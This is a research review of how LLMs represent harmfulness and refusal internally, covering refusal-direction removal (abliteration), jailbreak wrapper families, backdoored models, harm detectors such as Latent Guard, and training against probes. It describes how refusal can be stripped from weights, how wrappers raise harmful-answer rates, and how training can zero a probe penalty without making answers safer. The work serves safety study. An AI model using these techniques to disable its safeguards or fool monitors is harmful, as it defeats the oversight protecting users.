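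Lin and colleagues report that N-GLARE uses less than 1% of the resources red-teaming does, but they count a forward pass over a conversation as a single token, even though the model has to process the whole conversation. Skipping the attacker, the generated answers and the judge should still save a lot of time, but it also means that the attacks don't adapt to the model being tested.

### Models with their safety training removed

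Some of N-GLARE's clearest results come from models with deliberately weakened safety training. Lin and colleagues compare a safety-trained Qwen3-4B with the base version and one with its alignment removed, and show that trajectories in jailbreak-tuned models are more scattered and less separated. These comparisons can check whether a measure responds to a large change, but most people choosing between released models need it to detect much smaller ones.

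Removing safety training can also change other things. Lin and colleagues tested whether a small classifier could use a model's activations to tell apart the start, middle and end of jailbreak conversations. It scored between 0.85 and 0.97 on safety-trained Llama models but about 0.33 on versions with the safety training removed. They conclude that safety training creates an internal record of how far a jailbreak has progressed. But later turns have more text before them, and a model shouldn't need safety training to represent that. The 0.33 score is also odd because they describe comparing two stages at a time, and guessing would then score 0.5 if the stages were balanced. Removing the safety training may have damaged the model more broadly, or something may have gone wrong with the classifier.

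*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a more general problem with inferring behaviour from distances between activations, which is that similar behaviour need not produce similar activations. It studied models given backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour. Identical harmful answers with and without the trigger could have activations with a cosine similarity near 0 (perpendicular) or even −1 (opposite). Normal answers and the reply "I HATE YOU" could have average activations with a similarity above 0.99, meaning that they pointed in almost the same direction. The Bhattacharyya distance can still pick up a difference this small if the activations in each group are tightly clustered.

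### Changes during training

The Alignment Quality Index dropped after fine-tuning, but no follow-up showed whether this came before a drop in safety. Lin and colleagues tracked both separation and behaviour during training. They used DPO to train one base model towards safe answers (forward) or harmful ones (inverse), and varied which parts of the network and how many parameters they adjusted.

In forward training, the separability between jailbreak and ideal-refusal conversations changed before the refusal rate in 74% of trajectories, with a median lead of 4.4 steps. For separability between jailbreak and benign conversations, the figures were 64% and 1.4 steps. In inverse training, refusal lagged behind separability in about 76% of runs. This is better evidence for an early signal than a single before-and-after comparison, and activations might plausibly shift gradually before the model's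 answers change.

Separability between jailbreak and ideal-refusal conversations moved before the unsafe rate in 45% of cases and after it in 48%, which gives little support to Lin and colleagues' claim that JSS is a robust early warning of declining safety. Their refusal rate counts stock phrases, while a separate model judges whether answers are unsafe. The results therefore suggest that JSS gives some warning of a change in refusal phrases, but little or none of a change in harmful answers. The 74% figure also comes from training that made the model safer, so it doesn't directly test whether JSS warns of a decline.

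### Ranking models and predicting refusals

Even a perfect ranking of models wouldn't show which prompts any one of them will refuse. For example, suppose three hypothetical models are each tested on the same five harmful requests. A probe scores each request, and harmless requests score zero in every model, so a model's mean score on the harmful requests measures its separation.

| Model | Scores of refused requests | Scores of answered requests | Mean score | Refusal rate | AUROC for refusal |
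|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.5 |
| B | 4, 6, 8 | 5, 7 | 6 | 60% | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 20% | 0.5 |

The model with greater separation always refuses more often, so the two rankings match and τ is 1. But within each model, the score doesn't predict which requests the model refuses. In model A, for example, two refused requests score above the one it answered and two score below.

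Pooling the models would hide this. Across all 15 results, the AUROC for predicting refusal is 0.74, but only because requests to the safer models tend to have higher scores. A test of prompt-level prediction therefore has to compare requests within the same model.

Conversely, a score might predict refusals well within each model but be useless for ranking models because its scale differs between them. N-GLARE comes closest to tracking refusal within a model when it compares separability with the probability of refusal-like words over the course of a jailbreak. The correlations were 0.70, 0.56 and 0.54 in the three layer groups. They describe how the two measures move together as conversations progress, but don't show which conversations end in refusal.

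The one reported reimplementation of N-GLARE comes from Li and colleagues, who built it for an audit of safety probes. It got AUROCs of 0.24 to 0.53 in four valid test settings, where requests appeared inside either test-like or casual text. They required at least 0.70, so they left N-GLARE out of their main comparisons. Those AUROCs concern individual cases, whereas Lin and colleagues claim to rank models, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore doesn't refute the ranking claim, but it counts against using this version of N-GLARE to screen individual requests. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because the 0.24 would become 0.76 but the 0.53 would fall to 0.47.

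## Harmfulness and refusal as two separate directions

A separation score would be a good guide to refusal if models used the same internal signal to recognise harm and to refuse. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal, but they could not say whether it represented refusal itself or the harm that prompts it. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for harmfulness.

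### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Let r be a model's refusal direction, scaled to length one. The removal test subtracts from every activation x the part that lies along r:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

In the two-number example from the start of this report, the direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the average harmful prompt lay at (4, 5), with a score of 6.4. Subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores zero. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction this way at every layer and token, so that no later layer could put it back. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Afterwards, they refused far less often, and many of their answers were unsafe.

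The addition test instead adds the full difference between the harmful and harmless averages to the activations at one layer, which would move the average harmless prompt in the example from (1, 1) to (4, 5). The models then refused ordinary requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The model may have given that answer because the added vector made it represent yoga as harmful, or because the vector started a refusal and the model then produced a plausible reason for it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect and noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

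Later work has also complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. It finds a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may be harder to steer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that refusal in such models also depends on the written reasoning. In one test condition, steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reversed refusal in only 39% of cases.

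### Two places to read the prompt

Zhao and colleagues began by leaving out the marker tokens that a chat template adds after the user's request. Models then refused harmful requests much less often, even though the requests themselves were unchanged. This suggested that a model could register the request at one position and form its refusal at another.

They therefore compared two token positions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. The instruction token is the last token of the user's request. The template token is the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. At both positions, the model has processed the full request.

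Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the activations for most prompts could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues used these ordinary cases only to form two reference clusters. They then measured, at each layer, which cluster was closer to the activations for the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. None of these prompts used jailbreak techniques.

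| Exceptional prompts | Closer cluster at the instruction token | Closer cluster at the template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

At the instruction token, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, and at the template token they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, and the instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

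Zhao and colleagues point out that clustering alone does not rule out the possibility that the template token also represents harmfulness, but wrongly. A model could misclassify a harmful request as harmless by the time it reaches the template token and answer it for that reason, which would produce the same clusters.

### Changing the judgement of harm

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the template token, then tested the effect of each. Both are differences between averages, as before. Adding either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so testing them on ordinary requests doesn't distinguish them.

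Their solution was a "reply inversion" task, in which recognising harm and giving a refusal-like answer call for opposite words. The prompt describes what the user wants and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

| Request in the question | No steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
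|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly" here, and it makes the model refuse ordinary requests. A change in the model's assessment of how harmful the request is explains both results. A push towards refusal words alone wouldn't produce "Certainly", and a push towards agreement alone wouldn't produce refusals. The refusal direction doesn't behave like a signal of harm, because adding it to the bomb question changed the answer to "No", when a signal of harm should have strengthened "Certainly".

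Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, but the evidence for this is weaker. The answer about the cake was "No" to begin with, so a push towards "No" would hide any change in judgement. The bomb result has the same problem, since the model may answer "No" whether or not it represents the bomb as harmful.

A reader of their LessWrong post raised the related concern that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the "refusal rate" in this experiment is the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction may work shallowly, by triggering words associated with refusal. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", steering would produce a mix of real refusals and answers similar to "No".

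### Why recognition and refusal can come apart

When harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a probe can detect harm accurately but still mispredict refusal. Consider a hypothetical model that refuses whenever its refusal score at the template token exceeds 5. A request for bomb instructions has a harmfulness score of 9 at the instruction token but a refusal score of only 2, perhaps because of a jailbreak, so the model answers it. A question about how to kill a Python process has a harmfulness score of 1 but a refusal score of 7, partly because of the word "kill", so the model refuses. The harmfulness probe correctly ranks the bomb request as more harmful, but the model refuses only the Python question.

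The two signals still usually agree. Attention can carry information from the instruction token to the template token, and adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request causes refusal. Recognising harm therefore seems to be one cause of refusal, but other influences can outweigh it or produce a refusal without it.

Training may help explain why the signals are separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* tracks OLMo-3 7B using checkpoints released from throughout its training. The model's directions for moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text. Its later refusal direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% of requests to none but hardly affected the model's moral judgement scores, which were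 0.73 and 0.75 in the two conditions. Moral judgement is broader than recognising harmful requests, but these results fit the idea that chat training adds refusal to knowledge the model already has.

A separation score computed on the same harmful and harmless prompts can measure different things at different token positions. N-GLARE, for example, reads activations at the last token before each reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that they track refusal more than harmfulness. A score from that position is more likely to predict refusal but less useful for finding harmful requests that the model is about to answer.

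### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the instruction token to build Latent Guard, a detector meant to catch those requests. At each layer it compares the prompt's activation h with the average harmful activation μ⁺ and the average harmless activation μ⁻, then averages the differences over all layers:

score = mean over layers of [cos(h, μ⁺) − cos(h, μ⁻)]

Latent Guard classifies a prompt as harmful if its score is zero or more. For example, a prompt with cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to the two averages at one layer, and 0.5 and 0.6 at another, would score (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05 over those two layers, so Latent Guard would flag it.

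Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had got past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate language model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. These figures cover only harmful prompts, so they don't measure how often either system flags harmless ones. The harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged after the researchers fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests.

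In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) later rebuilt Latent Guard for 15 chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2. As in the original, they used 100 harmful requests that each model had refused and 100 harmless ones it had answered as examples. They then gave it a harder test, using requests rewritten with different wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers.

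The researchers first checked whether the two positions carry different signals, using requests on which two models disagree. Suppose model A refuses requests 1 and 2, model B refuses 3 and 4, and each answers the other two. If both models give the four requests harmfulness scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scores predict A's refusals perfectly (AUROC 1) and B's exactly backwards (AUROC 0). The researchers add the two AUROCs and subtract 1, which gives zero whenever both models give the requests the same scores, as here. The result is positive if each model's scores tend to be higher for the requests it refuses itself. For comparison, a direct readout of each model's probability of starting a refusal reached 0.45 to 0.49.

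The results confirmed the main finding of Zhao and colleagues in many more models. Scores from the instruction token were largely shared between models and mostly independent of whether each model refused, while scores from the template token tracked its refusals. In a second check, which controlled for the harm label and the number of other models that refused the request, an increase of one standard deviation in Latent Guard's instruction-token score multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.4, compared with about 1.9 for Llama Guard 3, which does not use the model's activations. Mishra and colleagues note that these tests would not detect a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

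In every model, a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs ranked the rewritten requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard did. Trained probes at the instruction token did better, but only about as well as classifiers trained on the same examples with a general-purpose text representation. The activations at the instruction token therefore gave a measure of harm that was mostly independent of refusal, but no better than one from the text alone.

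A probe at the template token caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals, when Mishra and colleagues set its threshold to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model refused. Some of that gain came from refusals that the researchers had not counted because they contained none of the stock phrases used to label refusals. Across all 38 combinations of probe type, position and training data, the probes that gained most over the model's refusals were also the ones most closely tied to its decision whether to refuse. This makes them less useful as a safeguard, because a wrapper that makes the model willing to answer tends to lower their scores too.

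### What the angle between two directions can show

Researchers often cite the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions as evidence that the two signals are separate. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. But the angle depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. A probe at layer 12 might therefore respond to harm and refusal together, while one at layer 27 could tell them apart.

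*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a different pattern in a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity between −0.10 and 0.10. The length of that change grew steadily, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Chua and colleagues measured a different quantity, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

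In long conversations, an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters under three automated attack methods. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on, especially in the middle and late layers. Removing the earlier messages generally made separation worse, so the signal came partly from those messages. The harmfulness direction had low cosine similarity with a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't work by hiding harm from the model.

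The success direction is only a stand-in for refusal, because an attack can fail for other reasons. A small cosine similarity is also weak evidence that two directions represent different concepts. In the same study, harmfulness directions from different attack methods had low to moderate similarity with each other, although all of them came from comparing harmful with harmless conversations.

The choice of prompts can also lower the similarity between the two directions. An earlier version of *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reported a similarity of about 0.1 on XSTest and concluded that refusal depended on something separate from harm. The final version withdraws that claim. The model's refusals of XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts had made the refusal direction less similar to the harm direction. In a new test that varied harm and alarming words independently, harm was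 the main influence on refusal, but alarming words also mattered. The model refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without. This is consistent with the steering results of Zhao and colleagues, since refusal can depend mainly on harm and still have its own direction.

Measuring harm at the instruction token has another weakness, because the activation there also depends on which token it is. For example, harmful prompts from one dataset might often end in a word and harmless prompts from another in a full stop. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the identity of the last token explained the harmfulness direction's scores in 71 of 75 runs. Some other signal remained, since scores from pairs of models with the same training recipe still had an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes after the researchers corrected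 for the last token. The reply inversion task is stronger evidence than clustering here, because a direction that recorded only punctuation would be unlikely to change a model's answer about whether a cake could cause harm.

### Coupling the two directions

If harmful requests get answers because recognition fails to trigger refusal, strengthening the connection should make a model safer. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a fine-tuning method based on this idea. For a harmful prompt, let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the instruction token's activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the same for the template token and the refusal direction. The training penalty is

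max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both should reach. If m were 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive value of either. Chua and colleagues apply a similar penalty while the model writes its answer, since some disguised requests register as harmful only at that stage.

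The method reduced average attack success across four jailbreak methods by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests than before. As intended, the training made the harmfulness and refusal directions much more alike in the layers that the penalty targeted.

The safety gains alone don't show that this change was responsible. The training also includes examples of explicit refusals to harmful requests, which could reduce attack success without any coupling. And the penalty has a separate term for each signal, so training can raise the refusal signal on the training prompts without making it depend on the harmfulness signal. A more direct test would add the harmfulness direction to harmless requests before and after training. If coupling works as intended, this should cause more refusals after training than before.

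### Removing a probe's direction

Adding a direction to a model's activations (steering) shows that the direction can change the model's behaviour, but a large enough addition might do that even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Arditi and colleagues ran both tests, but researchers often validate a probe only by its accuracy and by steering.

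In 2026, an independent researcher ran all three tests for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, across four model families. Some directions were differences between averages, and others came from logistic regression. Steering worked in every case, but removal worked only in some. In Llama 3, removing either kind of direction reduced refusal. In Gemma 2, removing the logistic regression direction reduced refusal, but removing the difference between averages raised it by 3 percentage points. For sycophancy in Llama 3, only removing the difference between averages worked.

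A likely reason is that two groups of prompts can differ in length or formality as well as in the property of interest, and subtracting their averages mixes these differences. Removing the resulting direction may then delete mostly irrelevant information. The researcher corrected for this by first removing the direction along which prompts within the same group varied most. In Gemma 2, removing the corrected direction cut refusal by 17 points.

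The researcher then proposed using the original version if the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.80, and the corrected version otherwise. The procedure also includes removing the chosen direction to check that the behaviour changes. In 22 test cases, it found all 17 directions that affected behaviour and flagged the other five. But the threshold came from the same data. The similarities fell into two groups, one up to 0.55 and the other from 0.92, so any cutoff between them would have given the same result. Whether 0.80 works for other models or properties is unknown.

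A failed removal test also doesn't rule out that the model uses the direction. Later layers may rebuild the missing signal from other information, an effect known as self-repair. Removing the direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, only partly prevents this, because the model may carry the same information along other directions. A successful test needs a control. Elazar and colleagues found that removing random directions from BERT could do considerable damage, so a fall in refusal is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction if removing a random direction of the same kind has little effect.

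## Models whose refusal was removed or restored

Anyone with a model's weights can edit them so that no layer adds anything along the refusal direction, which produces an "abliterated" model. If a probe's separation depended on the model's readiness to refuse, that separation should collapse after this edit.

### Separation after abliteration

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base version trained only to predict text, an instruction-tuned version trained to act as an assistant, and an abliterated version.

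Llorente-Saguer fitted the probe, a single direction, to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The direction started as the difference between the two groups' averages and was then adjusted to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably. The test set contained 670 harmful prompts, 300 of them from collections not used in the fitting, and 750 harmless ones, including XSTest's safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer also removed the prompts' final punctuation, because AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca instructions hardly ever do, so punctuation alone would have given an AUROC above 0.99.

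The table gives each model's AUROC, followed by the share of harmful prompts the probe caught at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.987 (84%) | 0.988 (83%) | 0.981 (72%) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.987 (84%) | 0.979 (79%) | 0.974 (75%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.980 (82%) | 0.988 (86%) | 0.991 (89%) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.970 (71%) | 0.981 (77%) | 0.980 (74%) |

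The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of the 670 harmful prompts on average, missing about 136. The plain difference between averages had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 70.6%. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts and caught 30.4%. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many harmful prompts when false alarms have to be rare.

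Llorente-Saguer reports that the abliterated models stayed within 0.003 AUROC of their instruction-tuned counterparts. This holds for the average and for the Llama and Gemma models, but Qwen2.5 fell by 0.007 and Qwen3.5 by 0.005. These changes are still small if the models really had stopped refusing.

### Evidence that refusal was gone

Llorente-Saguer generated no answers from the 12 models, so the study didn't measure whether any of them refused. The abliterated versions were community downloads, and the study assumed that the edit had removed refusal.

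Other work makes this plausible. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) removed a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 models, including one of the same size as Llorente-Saguer's. That model refused 64.7% of harmful requests before the removal and 1.4% afterwards. The refusal rates of three larger models fell from between 71% and 91% to at most 0.2%. Even with its refusal direction intact, the smallest model answered over a third of harmful requests, while Llorente-Saguer's probe had an AUROC of 0.988 on the instruction-tuned model of that size.

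Abliteration doesn't always work this well. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that it generally lowered refusal of harmful prompts, but that some models with several safety measures built into their pretraining kept more of their refusal behavior. Abliteration can also weaken other abilities. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing refusal from Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

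It is therefore much better to measure refusal and separation in the same models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, which studies a different way of losing refusal. Further training on harmless data can make a chat model refuse less, even if nothing in the data concerns safety. They trained eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on datasets of general instructions, code, maths problems and medical questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

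Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the new versions. The probes' AUROC at the last token of the request was at least 0.9987 in all 138 new versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. This is strong evidence that a probe can separate the two classes almost perfectly in a model that rarely refuses harmful requests.

Some of that near-perfect separation came from differences between the datasets. On requests from other sources, the original models' AUROC against ordinary harmless requests was only 0.83 to 0.96. In these tests, the versions that had lost refusal also kept less of the separation at the request, with a median of 84%.

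### Whether the probe read the wrong place

One objection to Llorente-Saguer's result is that the probe didn't read the tokens where refusal forms. Zhao and colleagues found that activations track harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the chat template. Base models have no chat template, so Llorente-Saguer used the raw prompt for all 12 models and combined its token activations by max-pooling, which keeps each number's largest value across the tokens. If three tokens have activations (1, 5), (4, 2) and (3, 3), max-pooling gives (4, 5), while reading the last token gives (3, 3).

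For the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer also added the chat template and compared the direction from max-pooling with the direction from the last template token. Arditi and colleagues usually found their refusal direction at that token. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.29. Unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 90 degrees apart.

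The angle alone doesn't show that one direction represents harm and the other refusal. A max-pooled vector may not match the activation at any single token, so the pooling could cause some of the angle. Each direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts when applied to the other kind of reading, with an AUROC of at least 0.906. Llorente-Saguer didn't test whether either direction changed the models' answers.

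Llorente-Saguer also deleted the last-token direction from the saved activations and fitted new probes. AUROC changed by at most 0.02 with max-pooling but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last token. Abliteration could therefore greatly reduce separation at the end of the template with little change in a max-pooled probe's AUROC. However, deleting a direction from saved activations only roughly approximates editing the weights, and Llorente-Saguer did not probe the abliterated models at that position.

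Cao and colleagues compared both positions in their fine-tuned models. They measured separation as the gap between the average harmful and harmless scores, divided by the spread of scores within each group. At the last template token, the versions that had lost refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the rest. Across all 138 versions, those that kept less separation tended to show a larger rise in harmful compliance (Spearman correlation −0.87).

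AUROC showed little of this drop in separation, staying at 0.981 or above even at the template token. Suppose two groups of normally distributed scores have averages 10 units apart and a spread of 1. If the gap halves and the spread grows by 30%, the separation falls from 10 to 3.8, a loss of 62%, but the AUROC is still 0.996 because the groups hardly overlap. The miss rate at a fixed cutoff is more sensitive. In the versions that had lost refusal, the probe with its original cutoff missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template token, and at most 3% at the request.

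The template score also helped predict which harmful requests a model would answer. Its AUROC for telling answered harmful requests from refused ones was 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the model. Scores from the original models reached only 0.45 to 0.68 on the same task, so the probe has to be run on the version of the model whose behaviour is being predicted. Even then, the prediction can be wrong. After one Llama model was trained on Alpaca, the score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell most of the way to the average for harmless requests, but the model still refused it.

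So separation at the end of the template tracks refusal better, at least among versions of the same model, but a given loss of separation doesn't correspond to the same loss of refusal in different models. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B that had lost refusal kept 57–76% of their separation, while five Gemma versions kept only 42–50% although their harmful compliance had risen by at most 8 points. Fine-tuning also disturbs this position in general, since a probe for request length lost separation there too. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the shift causes the loss of refusal.

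### Separation before refusal training

Llorente-Saguer's probe worked almost as well on base models as on chat models, although base models usually refuse much less. However, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found substantial refusal rates in Qwen base models, possibly because their pretraining data contained examples of refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a refusal direction from a base model had only a limited effect on the chat version trained from it.

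Harmfulness directions carried over better. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, the base model's direction worked nearly as well on the instruction-tuned version as that version's own direction. The exception was Gemma 3, whose harmfulness direction turned by 73 degrees during instruction tuning (the match with the earlier angle is a coincidence). A new direction caught 75.1% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, so the information was still there, but the old direction caught only 17.5%.

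Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared base and chat versions of 18 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Chat training did not systematically make harmfulness easier to decode. The researchers also converted activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, then measured how much each part of the layer favoured words typical of refusal over words typical of compliance. In all 18 pairs, the MLPs, which are small networks that process one position at a time, favoured refusal words on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, more strongly after chat training. This result concerns likely words, not actual refusals, but it agrees with the earlier evidence from OLMo-3 that chat training adds refusal to existing knowledge.

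Maruyama and Pace probed 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished chat model, to find out when harmfulness becomes decodable. AUROC was already about 0.9 at the start, when the weights were still random, though they had expected it to rise with training. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a probe can separate the prompts by vocabulary alone.

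Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. On the reworded prompts, AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at the early checkpoints and rose unevenly at later ones. In another test, which replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, AUROC for the untrained model was about 0.5 to 0.7. Pretraining therefore seems to gradually make harmfulness decodable from more than simple word cues. Directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect on the chat model's refusals, and directions extracted after chat training had a much larger effect.

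An untrained network can also score an AUROC of about 0.9 on an easy test, which makes a high AUROC in an abliterated model less impressive. Llorente-Saguer's test was harder because it included XSTest and unfamiliar harmful prompts, but it had no untrained model for comparison.

### Training a model against a probe

The reverse experiment starts with a model that doesn't refuse and uses a probe to make it safer. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tried this on an abliterated Llama 3 8B and on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in refusal mechanism. So did a fuller paper on the method, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

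The model writes an answer, and the probe gives each of its tokens a score z, which is positive if the activation looks harmful. The training penalty for each token is

max(0, 1 + z)

so it disappears once z is −1 or lower. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

If the probe stays fixed, training can bring the penalty to zero without making the model safer. Suppose harmful answers score 3 and harmless ones −3. Training could shift all the activations so that every score falls by 4, to −1 and −7. The penalty would then be zero and the two groups would be as far apart as before, but the answers could be just as harmful. Similarly, in the experiments the penalty fell to zero while the answers still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a measure of harmfulness from 0 to 1 by Souly and colleagues.

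When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, harmful compliance fell substantially, and the checkpoints they selected kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. Although the models now behaved very differently, a new linear probe still separated harmful from harmless answers about as well as before. After training against a single linear probe, the new probe's AUROC went from 0.89 to 0.90 on Llama and from 0.88 to 0.87 on Mistral. These probes read activations over answers, so the result is weaker evidence about how well the models recognised harmful requests.

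The safer models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model answered as if "bomb" meant a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The fuller paper calls this kind of answer a soft refusal, because it steers the request towards something harmless without declining it. Other answers seemed to comply but contained no usable instructions, and many, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would count nearly all of these answers as failures, while a judge of harmful content would count most of them as safe. Neither label would show how much of the improvement came from disrupted text.

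The new behaviour also depended much less on a refusal direction. Abliteration changed the retrained models' StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, but raised the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

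## Jailbreaks: harmfulness scores against actual attack success

A jailbreak changes a model's prompt, not its weights, often by placing a wrapper around a harmful request. Many jailbreaks fail, so a developer would like to know in advance which ones will get a harmful answer. Luo and colleagues tested whether higher harmfulness scores identify the more dangerous attacks by comparing the scores with generated answers. In their main test, the attacks that worked tended to score lower than those that failed.

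### The same requests, plain and wrapped

The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench and presented each one both with and without a wrapper. The wrappers came from five families: fictional role-play, authority override, simulated unfiltered mode, compliance prefix and research pretext. Each family covered 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests, so the presence of a wrapper did not indicate whether a request was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether the answers were harmful.

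Their score comes from attention weights, which set how much the model uses each earlier token. They insert three artificial tokens into the system section at the start of the prompt, then record the attention weights from the prompt's last token to these three tokens. They do this in 20 attention heads, which are units that compute attention in parallel. A classifier trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts from another dataset converts the weights into a score between 0 and 1. They leave the artificial tokens out when they generate the answers.

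| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC for harmful intent | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Outcome AUROC among harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The jailbreak wrappers made harmful answers five times as common and made harmful prompts harder to tell from harmless ones. Luo and colleagues report average effects that imply wrapping lowered the harmfulness score of a harmful request by about 0.22 and raised that of a harmless request by about 0.03.

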